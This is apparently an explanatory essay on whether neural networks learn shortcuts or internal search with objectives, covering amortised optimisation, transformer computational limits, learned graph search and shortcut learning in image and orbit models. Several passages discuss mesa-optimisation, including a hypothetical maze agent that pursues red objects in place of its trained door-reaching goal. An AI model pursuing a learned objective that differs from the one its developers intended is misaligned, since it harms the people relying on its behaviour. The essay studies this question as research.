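# Whether deep learning systems use learned shortcuts or pursue explicit objectives, and whether scale changes the answer

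## What it means to optimise an objective or to use a learned shortcut

Deep learning systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic training process sets the parameters from data. Nobody writes down how a trained network should get from a question to an answer, so researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure it learned. The network may search, comparing options against some objective and keeping the best, or it may apply a collection of learned rules that happened to give good answers in training. The difference affects how a system will behave in situations unlike its training data, and many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on an assumption about which procedure systems use.

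A chess position illustrates the contrast. White, to move, has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on f8. White's best move is queen to g8, which looks absurd because the rook can take the queen. The king can't take it because the knight guards g8, so the rook must, and it then blocks the king's only escape square. The knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate.

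A program that uses tree search finds the queen move by setting up the position after each legal move, then after each reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking three moves ahead (White, Black, White) means about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play, and looking ten moves ahead means about 6 × 10^14. Practical engines discard most of these lines early.

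A policy network, which maps a situation straight to a choice of action, does none of this explicitly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained several chess networks on the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search. One kind of network receives the position as 77 symbols, runs it once through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The surrounding program plays the most probable one. If the training games included enough boxed-in kings, the network may rank queen to g8 first, although no program ever set up the position that follows it. Memory alone cannot explain such play, because chess has about 10^47 positions (*Learning to Play*, 2026) and almost every new game soon reaches some that no training set contains.

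"Don't put your queen where a rook can take it" is a heuristic, a rule that gives good answers in the cases it was fitted to without computing the general solution. Following it here makes White miss a forced checkmate in two moves, although White has far more material and can still win slowly. A network that had learned only that rule would be using a shortcut, a learned solution that takes less computation than the intended one and may fail in cases the training data did not cover. A policy network that plays queen to g8 has clearly learned something better, but we cannot tell what from the move alone.

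### Direct and amortised optimisation

Direct optimisation means computing an answer to each new case by comparing options against an objective at the time of use. Let x be the situation, a a possible answer, and U(a; x) a number for how good that answer is in that situation. Then the answer is

a* = argmax over a of U(a; x)

where "argmax over a" picks out the a that makes the quantity after it largest. In chess, x is the position, a is a move and U is the chance of winning after it.

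Amortised optimisation does the expensive work earlier. Someone gathers many situations together with good answers to them, and then fits a function f_φ, whose parameters are φ, to reproduce the answers:

φ* = argmin over φ of E[L(a*, f_φ(x))]

L, the loss, measures how far the function's output is from the good answer, and E averages this over the training situations. After training, the answer to a new case is f_φ*(x), one evaluation of the fitted function. U influenced the parameters through the training examples, but it is not used to compute the new answer.

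To amortise computation is to spread it over many uses, which can save a great deal of time. The term came into this field from statistical inference, according to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), which gives an example from a model that compresses images. Solving a batch of 1,024 small optimisation problems from scratch took about 8 seconds, while a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos puts at 25,000 times faster.

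Whether the bargain pays depends on how often one uses the result. Suppose training costs C units of computation, one search costs s, and one forward pass (a single run of an input through the network's fixed sequence of layers) costs f. Answering n cases by search costs n × s. Answering them with the network costs C + n × f. The two totals meet at

n = C / (s − f)

and beyond that point the network is cheaper. With C = 10^12, s = 10^6 and f = 10^3, they meet after about a million uses. After ten million uses, search has cost 10^13 units and the network a tenth of that. The sum assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which they often do not, and C has to include the price of the examples. For the largest training set of Ruoss and colleagues, labelling the positions came to roughly 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor. The search did not go away; it happened beforehand.

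Amos also writes that the method tends to work when answers vary predictably with the situation, there are not too many numbers to predict, and the range of situations isn't too wide. The weakness of direct optimisation is that it needs an objective it can evaluate, a usable model of what each option leads to, and a full search every time.

### What training puts into a network

The usual training method is gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, and uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce that loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction and takes the next batch. Ruoss and colleagues did this 10 million times with batches of 4,096 examples.

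Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it correct answers. The network acts, a procedure scores the result, and the training program changes the parameters to make actions followed by high scores more probable. This too can count as amortised optimisation. Amos explains that the loss can be the objective itself, averaged over many situations, rather than the distance from a known solution. The fitted policy then approximates the solution to a control problem without anyone having solved it for each situation.

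In both methods the objective is part of the training program. If that program is deleted, including its loss function, the trained network will run exactly as before. The network may or may not contain an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the standard treatment of this question, distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. For example, a bottle cap is optimised to keep water in, because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does not carry out any search.

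"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with its own objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it refers to one level below.) The training program's criterion is called the base objective, and the model's own criterion is called the mesa-objective. The chess engine Stockfish is an optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote its search and the term only covers search produced by training.

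An agent can learn an objective that differs from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so the agent could learn either objective. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that searches for routes to red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The agent may also have neither objective and have learned only a set of turning rules that lead to doors in mazes like the ones it trained on.

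Not everyone accepts internal search as the right test. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously hard to define, and called the 2019 definition a very mechanistic one. A well-known alternative is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, a system that follows the turning rules might count as having a goal if the rules worked in enough mazes. The advantage of the mechanistic definition is that an investigator could in principle find a search process inside a network. But it is unclear what would count as "searching" among millions of multiplications.

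### Three questions with separate answers

Much of the disagreement about whether networks "have goals" conflates three questions: whether a network searches, whether it represents an objective, and whether its behaviour consistently serves one goal. Simple systems show that the answers can differ.

A table for noughts and crosses can list a perfect move for every position. The board has nine squares with three possible states each, so the table needs fewer than 3^9 = 19,683 rows. A program that looks up its moves in this table never loses, whatever the opponent does, so its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that it reliably brings about one outcome. But the program makes no comparisons, and no entry in the table represents winning. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) notes that training a network on this game need not produce a search either, since simple rules are enough for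 perfect play. Chess players use much larger tables of the same type for endings with few pieces. Computers build these tables before the game by working backwards from checkmate.

Unlike the table, a thermostat holds a target, the set temperature, and uses it to choose between heating and not heating. So it has an explicit objective in the minimal sense of a criterion represented inside the system and used to choose between options. But it applies one fixed rule to the gap between the target and the measured temperature rather than searching.

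A planner can read its goal from a prompt. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program close to this as a model of human beginners. Given the rules of a board game, it looks one step ahead for each available move and scores the result by how far it advances the player's goal and blocks the opponent's. Across the paper's 121 games, the same planner builds lines where completing one wins and avoids them where completing one loses. It represents an objective and searches, though only shallowly, but its behaviour doesn't serve any single outcome across games.

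A claim about a system's goal is useful only if it rules out some behaviour in circumstances not yet tried. The planner's behaviour can fairly be described as pursuing one constant goal, which is to do what the prompt asks. But saying that the planner has this goal is a claim about how it treats prompts in general, including whether it ever acts to protect its instructions or to obtain different ones. A planner that merely copies a goal into its search and runs it does neither. Hubinger and colleagues face a related difficulty with the behavioural objective, their term for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Any object has one if the description is loose enough, since even a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

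The 2019 work links the three questions by assuming that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, though according to a footnote, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The table and the planner suggest that it is neither, at least in small cases. Large networks could still be different, and settling that requires evidence about them.

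### A range, and where people fall on it

Few real systems are purely direct optimisers or purely amortised. Stockfish is a direct optimiser with an amortised component, because it searches through lines of play but scores the position at the end of each line with a neural network. Another of the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues estimates the value of a given move. The surrounding program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so it compares options using a learned estimate, but only one move deep. Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which never access the objective after training, from semi-amortised models, which start from a learned guess and improve it by accessing the objective a few times.

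Developers have the same choice with language models. They can have the model write a hundred answers to each question and keep the one to which a reward model, a second network that scores answers, gives the highest score. This is direct optimisation over a small set. Alternatively, they can use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning until a single answer tends to be about as good as the best of the hundred, which amortises the selection.

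Psychologists have studied a similar division in people for decades, between habit and planning. *Motivational control of habits* defines a habit strictly, as an action that the right stimulus triggers and that persists even when its outcome has lost its value. Planning uses knowledge of an action's consequences, so behaviour changes as soon as the outcome's value does. The computational versions are model-free learning, which stores how much reward each action has produced, and model-based learning, which evaluates actions by simulating where they lead. These match the amortised and direct ends of the range, respectively, fairly well though not perfectly.

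Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that distinguishes repeating rewarded choices (model-free) from planning (model-based). A participant picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other symbol's stage otherwise, and a further choice there may win money. Suppose someone picks symbol A, lands in the stage that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner would pick A again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based planner would pick B because it is more likely to lead back to the stage where the win occurred. Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. The best-fitting mixture gave a median weight of 61% to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones.

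Those percentages deserve some caution, because it is hard to infer a mechanism from choices alone, even in a task that researchers designed for the purpose. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, which used the task, notes that people who have misunderstood the instructions can look model-free, and that simulated model-free agents can look model-based under some conditions.

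The speed and effort of an answer are also not reliable signs of whether it came from planning or habit. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) gave people the same two-stage task together with a distracting second one. The distraction made choices less model-based on the first day, but it had no detectable effect on how model-based choices were in a group that had practised the main task alone for two days. Practice may have made their planning efficient enough to run alongside another task. The researchers also suggest that people may have done the calculation at the end of each trial and stored the result for the next choice, which would be a very local form of amortisation.

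People also vary how much they search. In more than 12 million online chess games, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found that players thought longer in positions where a deep engine search would improve most on a shallow one, and that this pattern was more marked in stronger players. Beginners at an unfamiliar game seem to search only a little. The one-step planner of Collins and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates of how a new game would turn out, against 65% for a version that searched about five moves deep and 47% for random play. These findings are not evidence about what artificial networks do, but they make a mix of search and learned shortcuts the natural thing to expect. They also suggest asking how much a system searches, and when, rather than whether it is "an optimiser".

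### What "scale" can mean

The claim that larger systems will rely less on shortcuts is ambiguous, because "scale" covers at least four quantities:

- model size, the number of parameters;
- training data, the number and variety of examples;
- reinforcement learning, the amount of training on scored attempts;
- computation at the time of use, such as a deeper tree search or a longer chain of thought, the text that a language model writes for itself before answering, which lets it compute over many forward passes.

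These four need not have the same effect. More parameters and more data can produce a function that fits better but might still be a larger collection of heuristics. More reinforcement learning changes which behaviour gets strengthened, so it could favour either a general search or a trick that suits the scoring procedure. Extra computation at the time of use can add search without changing any parameters. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, tested the networks of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, both alone and with 400 simulated continuations per move. They also varied model size and the amount of data separately for their own networks. Such comparisons are seldom possible with commercial language models, because a new release usually changes several of the four at once.

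## What theory says about fixed-depth networks and learned search

Some theorems about neural networks concern what a network can represent, meaning whether any setting of its parameters would make it carry out a given procedure. Others concern what training can find, given a particular starting point and kind of data. We can't infer from either type of theorem what ordinary training will find when several procedures fit the data equally well, and claims about how real systems work usually depend on knowing this.

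### How much one forward pass can compute

Most of these results are about the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues. A transformer turns each token of its input (a short piece of text, or one of the 77 symbols that encode a chess position) into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates all the lists at once. First, attention gives each token a weighted sum of information from other tokens. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each list separately.

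Developers fix the number of layers before training. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so the longest chain of dependent steps in a 96-layer network is a small multiple of 96, however long the input is. Widening the layers adds parameters, but it only lets the network do more computation in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise with circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A threshold gate takes a set of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, in the mirror-image version, at most k). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve when the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that every number inside the transformer has O(log n) bits, i.e.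 at most a constant multiple of log n, and proved the first inclusion in this chain:

problems a transformer can solve in one forward pass ⊆ uniform TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ P

"Uniform" means that one simple program can write out the circuit for every n. NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, L contains the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and P contains those solvable in polynomial time. The later inclusions are textbook facts. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so using higher precision in practice does not avoid it.

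TC⁰ is large enough to include multiplying and dividing long integers. But if TC⁰ differs from P, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, then one forward pass cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal also list the general planning problem, which is to find a plan for reaching a goal from a starting state with a given set of actions. This result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, because general planning is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, a class provably larger than L.

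A simpler hard problem is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. Even if we allow only the 60 rearrangements that mathematicians call even, this problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, a result from the 1980s that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates. So a transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can solve it at every length only if TC⁰ = NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of the two classes as widely believed but unproven. *Ceiling of a Task* assumes a version of this separation and derives that the cup problem would then be hard on average, not just on a few inputs.

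Merrill and Sabharwal emphasise that all these limits apply only once n is large enough. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the theorem does not rule out perfect chess in one forward pass. They still suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, and they suggest that this tradeoff may be a weakness of scaling itself. They also mention, without evidence, that the restriction might instead help learning by leaving fewer procedures to choose from.

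Their theorem does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so after t tokens the computation has passed through the layers t times. This makes a solution to the cup problem easy to represent, because the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, and each new line needs only one small update. In later work, the same two researchers proved that, under some technical conditions, transformers that write polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. Of the four meanings of scale, computation at the time of use therefore removes this limit, while extra width does not.

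Long chains also accumulate errors. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, consider a model that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and recovers from a wrong state with probability at most c. They prove that its long-run chance of being wrong is at least 1 − c/(c + ε), which is 20% for ε = 1% and c = 4%. Irrelevant text accumulating in the context raises ε. To avoid this, they ran small transformers in a loop and gave them only the relevant block of an external memory at each step. After training on step-by-step examples, these models solved more than 99% of new problems in two puzzles.

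One of the puzzles is to sort a stack of pancakes by repeatedly flipping the top part. The models learned a fixed recipe of repeatedly bringing the largest unsorted pancake to the top and flipping it into place. Following this recipe takes many serial steps but no comparison of alternatives, so a long chain of thought is not by itself a sign of search.

### Shortcuts that reproduce a long computation

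Tracking the cups is an example of simulating an automaton, a device with a finite number of states that changes state with every input symbol. The obvious method takes one step per symbol:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here σ_t is symbol number t, q_t is the state after reading it, and δ is the rule for changing state. A 12-layer transformer reading 100 symbols does not have enough layers to apply δ one symbol at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated what it does instead in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They define a shortcut as a solution that simulates the automaton on T symbols using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense may fail on some inputs or be correct on all of them.

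For example, a light switch is initially off. The symbol 1 flips it, and 0 leaves it alone. On the input 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, the step-by-step method gives the states 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, where 1 means on, so the light ends up on.

A quicker method combines the instructions with one another before applying them to the switch. Write F for flip and K for keep:

- first round: FK, FF, KF, FK become F, K, F, F;
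- second round: FK, FF become F, K;
- third round: FK becomes F.

The eight symbols together have the effect of a single flip, which we found in three rounds instead of eight steps. Doubling the length adds only one round, so 100 symbols need seven rounds and 1,000 need ten. The method works for any automaton because combining two instructions always gives another table from states to states. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of depth O(log T) and moderate width can run this method on T symbols.

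The light switch has an even shorter solution, with one layer. Attention that weights all earlier positions equally gives the proportion of 1s so far. Combined with the position, this gives the number of 1s, which is five here. The MLP then outputs 1 if the number is odd. Liu and colleagues used a theorem from algebra to show that such solutions are common. Many automata break down into counters and resettable memories, and a transformer can simulate these automata with a depth that doesn't depend on T. The exceptions are automata that contain something like the five-cup problem. Two layers are enough to track someone walking left and right in a corridor with walls, because the network can locate the most recent collision with a wall and add up the steps since then.

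These results are about what networks can represent, so Liu and colleagues also trained networks to see whether gradient descent would find such solutions. They used 19 automata, networks of 1 to 16 layers, and sequences of 100 symbols. Training covered at most a million of the at least 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sequences, so memorisation could not have worked. On every automaton, including the one for rearranging five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. This result is compatible with the circuit bound, since seven rounds suffice for 100 symbols. Training was erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued. In the corridor task, some attention heads (the units that do the mixing within a layer) picked out the most recent collisions, as in the theoretical construction.

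The learned solutions failed outside the training distribution. In the light-switch task, each training symbol had an even chance of being 1, so a sequence of 100 symbols had about 50 1s, and one with 80 would occur less than once in a billion sequences. A network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd has therefore seen no examples that teach it the answer for 80. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, with errors at counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which applies the same update at every symbol, made no such errors.

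The shortcut of counting and then taking the remainder is a correct method. The network fails because it learned the last step as a table, and its training data covered only some of the possible counts. More varied data would extend the table, but never to every count. Liu and colleagues then had the same type of network write out the state after each symbol, and biased its attention towards recent positions. With these changes, the network learned the step-by-step rule and stayed accurate on unusual and longer sequences.

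### Gradient descent inside attention layers

Simulating an automaton is not optimisation, but a forward pass can do that too, at least in simple cases. The best-known example comes from von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) and a new input x_q, and the network must predict the matching output. Someone fitting a linear model y = Wx to the pairs could minimise the squared error

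L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

by gradient descent. Starting from W = 0, one step with step size η gives

W₁ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and the prediction for the new input is then

W₁ x_q = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

Now compare this with attention. Each position supplies a key k_i and a value v_i, and the position making the prediction supplies a query q. Linear attention, a simplified version that uses the raw match between key and query as the weight, outputs

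Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

If the parameters give k_i = x_i, q = x_q and v_i = (η/N) y_i, the two sums are identical, so one linear-attention layer computes the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give.

More layers allow more gradient steps. Each layer can also subtract the current prediction from the stored y_i, leaving the errors y_i − W₁ x_i, which are all the next step needs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 3, the second 4.5 and the third 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random problems of this kind, its predictions closely matched one step of gradient descent.

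This example is a borderline case of direct optimisation as defined so far. The network improves its answer to each new case at the time of use, and the improvement lowers a definite quantity. But no part of it evaluates L or compares two candidate values of W. The parameters contain the formula for the gradient, which can also be described as a similarity-weighted average of the example outputs. The objective measures only how well a line fits the pairs in the prompt, and the number of steps cannot exceed the number of layers. The result shows that optimisation can happen within a forward pass, but it does not imply that the network has goals concerning anything outside its prompt.

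### Searching graphs and trees

Two proofs from 2026 concern search in a more familiar sense. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) is about finding a path through a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The prompt lists the links, the target and the starting point, and the network writes one point after another. The procedure is depth-first search, which moves to a linked point not yet visited or, if there is none, goes back to the point it came from.

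Two layers are enough for this search. The first copies information between neighbouring tokens, so that the token for each link's end also records where the link begins. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to every point linked from the current one and cancels the scores of points already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived. The network picks the highest score, so it backtracks only when there is no unvisited point to move to. If A links to B and C, C links to D, and D is the target, the network might write A, B, A, C, D, trying B first and then backtracking. A one-layer network can also do this in principle, but on densely linked graphs with N points its size (attention heads × width × precision) must grow like N², compared with N log N for two layers.

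Further layers add look-ahead. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction with k layers, for k of at least 3, the network first checks whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a limited number of steps, and moves there if so. Counting the move itself, the check reaches

1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead

With three layers that is 2 steps, enough to go straight from A to C in the example. With six layers it is 9, and with twelve it is 513. The growth is exponential because the network combines results, as with the light switch. If every point's record lists what lies within r steps, a single layer can join these lists to find what lies within 2r steps. A twelve-layer network is therefore not limited to looking twelve steps ahead.

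The construction has limits that matter when comparing it with planning in the world. It only determines whether the target is within range, and does not find the shortest path or guarantee a faster search overall. Its attention lets every position draw on later ones as well as earlier ones, unlike in the usual language models. Most importantly, the prompt lists the whole graph, and the network's width grows with the number of points because each has its own coordinates. Chess has too many possible positions for this, so a chess network that looks ahead, as later evidence suggests some do, must use a more selective method.

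Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can find such a search covers only the two-layer version, under strict conditions. The first layer and much of the second are set in advance, and gradient descent adjusts only the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. The training data consist of correct search traces on a single graph, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, under every possible relabelling of its points. The starting values must also lie on the right side of a boundary. From some completely uniform starting values, the head for going back may never become active. When these conditions hold, the network learns to search every directed graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. Because the training traces demonstrate the search, the theorem explains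 how a network can generalise it but not why a network would invent it.

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning, can teach a simplified two-head transformer to explore and backtrack without demonstrations. The agent moves through a tree that it cannot see in advance, where every branching point has k branches. At each step it can go back up or take one of the branches down. It is rewarded only for reaching a hidden goal at the end of some branch, and an episode ends in failure if it repeats a move it has already made at that point. During training, one head comes to suppress branches already tried, and the other comes to trigger a retreat from dead ends.

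The proof depends on the order of the training tasks. The agent trains first on trees with one level of branches and then on trees with two. It then succeeds with probability close to 1 on deeper trees, up to a depth fixed in advance. If training stops after the one-level trees, the probability of success on a tree with l levels and k branches at each point falls roughly as 1/k^(l−1), so with three branches each extra level divides it by about three. One-level trees never require the agent to leave an intermediate point after exhausting its branches, so it does not learn to. The same dependence appears in the title of *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only with the Right Data*.

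These networks clearly search, but it is less clear that they have an objective. In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network, the target determines when the search stops but not which move comes next. Only the look-ahead version uses the target to choose between moves. Yang and colleagues' agent reacts to labels that mark dead ends and has no representation of reward, yet its behaviour reliably serves one outcome across trees it has not seen before. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective, so an agent can search and pass a behavioural test for goals without meeting the definition.

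### Which solution training finds

Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons in 2019 to expect training to produce mesa-optimisers on some tasks and not on others. One concerns variety. Suppose a training program can do a total amount P of optimisation, and the task contains N kinds of situation. It can spend an amount x on building an internal optimiser, which then improves the response to every situation by f(x). It spreads the rest over the N situations separately. The improvement per situation is

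(P − x)/N + f(x)

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. For example, if f(x) = √x and P = 10,000, the best choice is x = N²/4, up to the whole budget. That is 25 units for 10 kinds of situation and 2,500 for 100. With 200 or more, the program should put the whole budget into the internal optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and use evolution as an example. Plants have fairly simple fixed responses, while animals with brains work out responses to circumstances that evolution never dealt with individually.

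The division by N is the doubtful step, because it assumes that without an internal optimiser the training program must deal with each kind of situation separately. Training covered almost none of the possible sequences for the networks of Liu and colleagues, yet they handled new ones well with a single rule for counting, which involves no search. Variety favours a general procedure over a table, but that procedure will be a search only if the task has no general rule that needs less computation. The pancake puzzle has such a rule if any solution will do. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, and search would be more useful to a system trained to do that.

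Another argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure with an objective may be much shorter to describe than a long list of responses. The graph network supports this rather well. Because of the symmetry in Ma and Sojoudi's training data, everything it learns reduces to eight numbers, and it uses these for all 2^256 possible graphs on 16 points. But what counts as simple depends on the architecture. The shortest description of the light switch is "flip at every 1", but the transformers that had to answer in one forward pass learned to count instead, because they had too few layers to apply the short rule 100 times. They learned the short rule once they could write down intermediate states. If the same holds for search, it is more likely to be found in models with a long chain of thought than in single forward passes. The experiments on reasoning models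 can test this.

Search takes computation every time it is used, which weighs against these arguments. Hubinger and colleagues expect training that rewards speed to work against mesa-optimisers, for the same reason that amortisation saves computation when a system answers many cases. This pressure is weaker within a single forward pass, which takes the same time whatever the layers compute, though search still uses layers and width that could have done something else. Time matters directly for an agent that acts over many steps, but Yang and colleagues found that this changed the order of the search rather than removing it. They showed that when goals are more common down some branches than others, discounting later rewards makes the best policy a search that tries the likeliest branches first, and in their experiments the agent learned this ordering. Such an agent combines search with a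 heuristic, so if the goals moved, it would presumably still find them, but more slowly.

Hubinger and colleagues also asked whether small adjustments to the parameters can reach an optimiser at all, even where one would perform best. Later results are encouraging for learned search but narrow. Both 2026 proofs simplify the network so much that few rival solutions remain, and neither covers a full-size transformer trained from random starting values on ordinary text. Ma and Sojoudi say that large trained models seem to search only approximately and with the help of heuristics.

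Among these proofs, the first stage of Yang and colleagues' training comes closest to comparing two competing solutions. On one-level trees, a complete search and an incomplete rule that never backtracks from an intermediate point both earn almost full reward, and training with policy gradient produced the incomplete rule. The complete search emerged only with training on two-level trees, where the incomplete rule loses reward. In their experiments, the first stage ran for 1,000 updates and the second for 49,600.

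## Tests of outward behaviour

A network's behaviour can reveal which procedure it learned if the candidate procedures give different results on some inputs, as the complete search and the incomplete rule of Yang and colleagues did on two-level trees. To test ordinary trained networks, researchers likewise find or build inputs on which the intended solution and a suspected shortcut give different answers, and check which one the network gives.

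### Shortcuts in image recognition

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It could have been using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. When the researchers moved the shapes so that location no longer predicted the category, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The network had learned to use location, and nothing in its training data indicated that it should use shape instead.

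The same thing happens in practical systems. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

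"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) says that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. In its star-and-moon pictures, a network can classify the shapes by their location. That rule would also correctly classify a billion more pictures with the same layout, so training on them would not correct it, whereas pictures with the shapes elsewhere would immediately produce errors. Larger datasets help to the extent that they include more exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on beaches.

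Better average performance has not made image classifiers reliable on inputs chosen to mislead them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) still listed them, along with language models, among systems that fail catastrophically on such inputs. Researchers disagree about whether changing the architecture helps. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, are an older type than vision transformers. Tseng and colleagues cite five studies that found vision transformers modestly more robust and five that contest this.

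### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned the law of gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler predicted orbits accurately before Newton by fitting ellipses, so good predictions don't require this law. A question about forces can separate the two methods.

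Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from a baseline that predicts no movement.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a small new dataset, so that it would output forces instead of positions. In the first test, they gave it the true force for 1% of the observations in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining observations were poor. In the second, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They passed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches through formulas for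 one that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all.

The network could not have inferred the strength of the force from a planet's path alone, because the path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore added two true force values from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data, so that within one orbit the network only had to account for distance. They also pretrained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the regression gave F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which was also wrong.

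As a further control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar training cases. The regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so neither the amount of data nor the regression program explains the network's failure. However, the method was given the relevant quantities directly, while the network had to extract them from a list of coordinates.

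Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each standing for a narrow range of positions. The tokens started with random internal representations, so the network had no initial information about which ranges were close together. After training, the best linear readout of a token's position still captured only 86% of the variation. The force depends on distance, which a network cannot compute accurately when it represents positions this badly.

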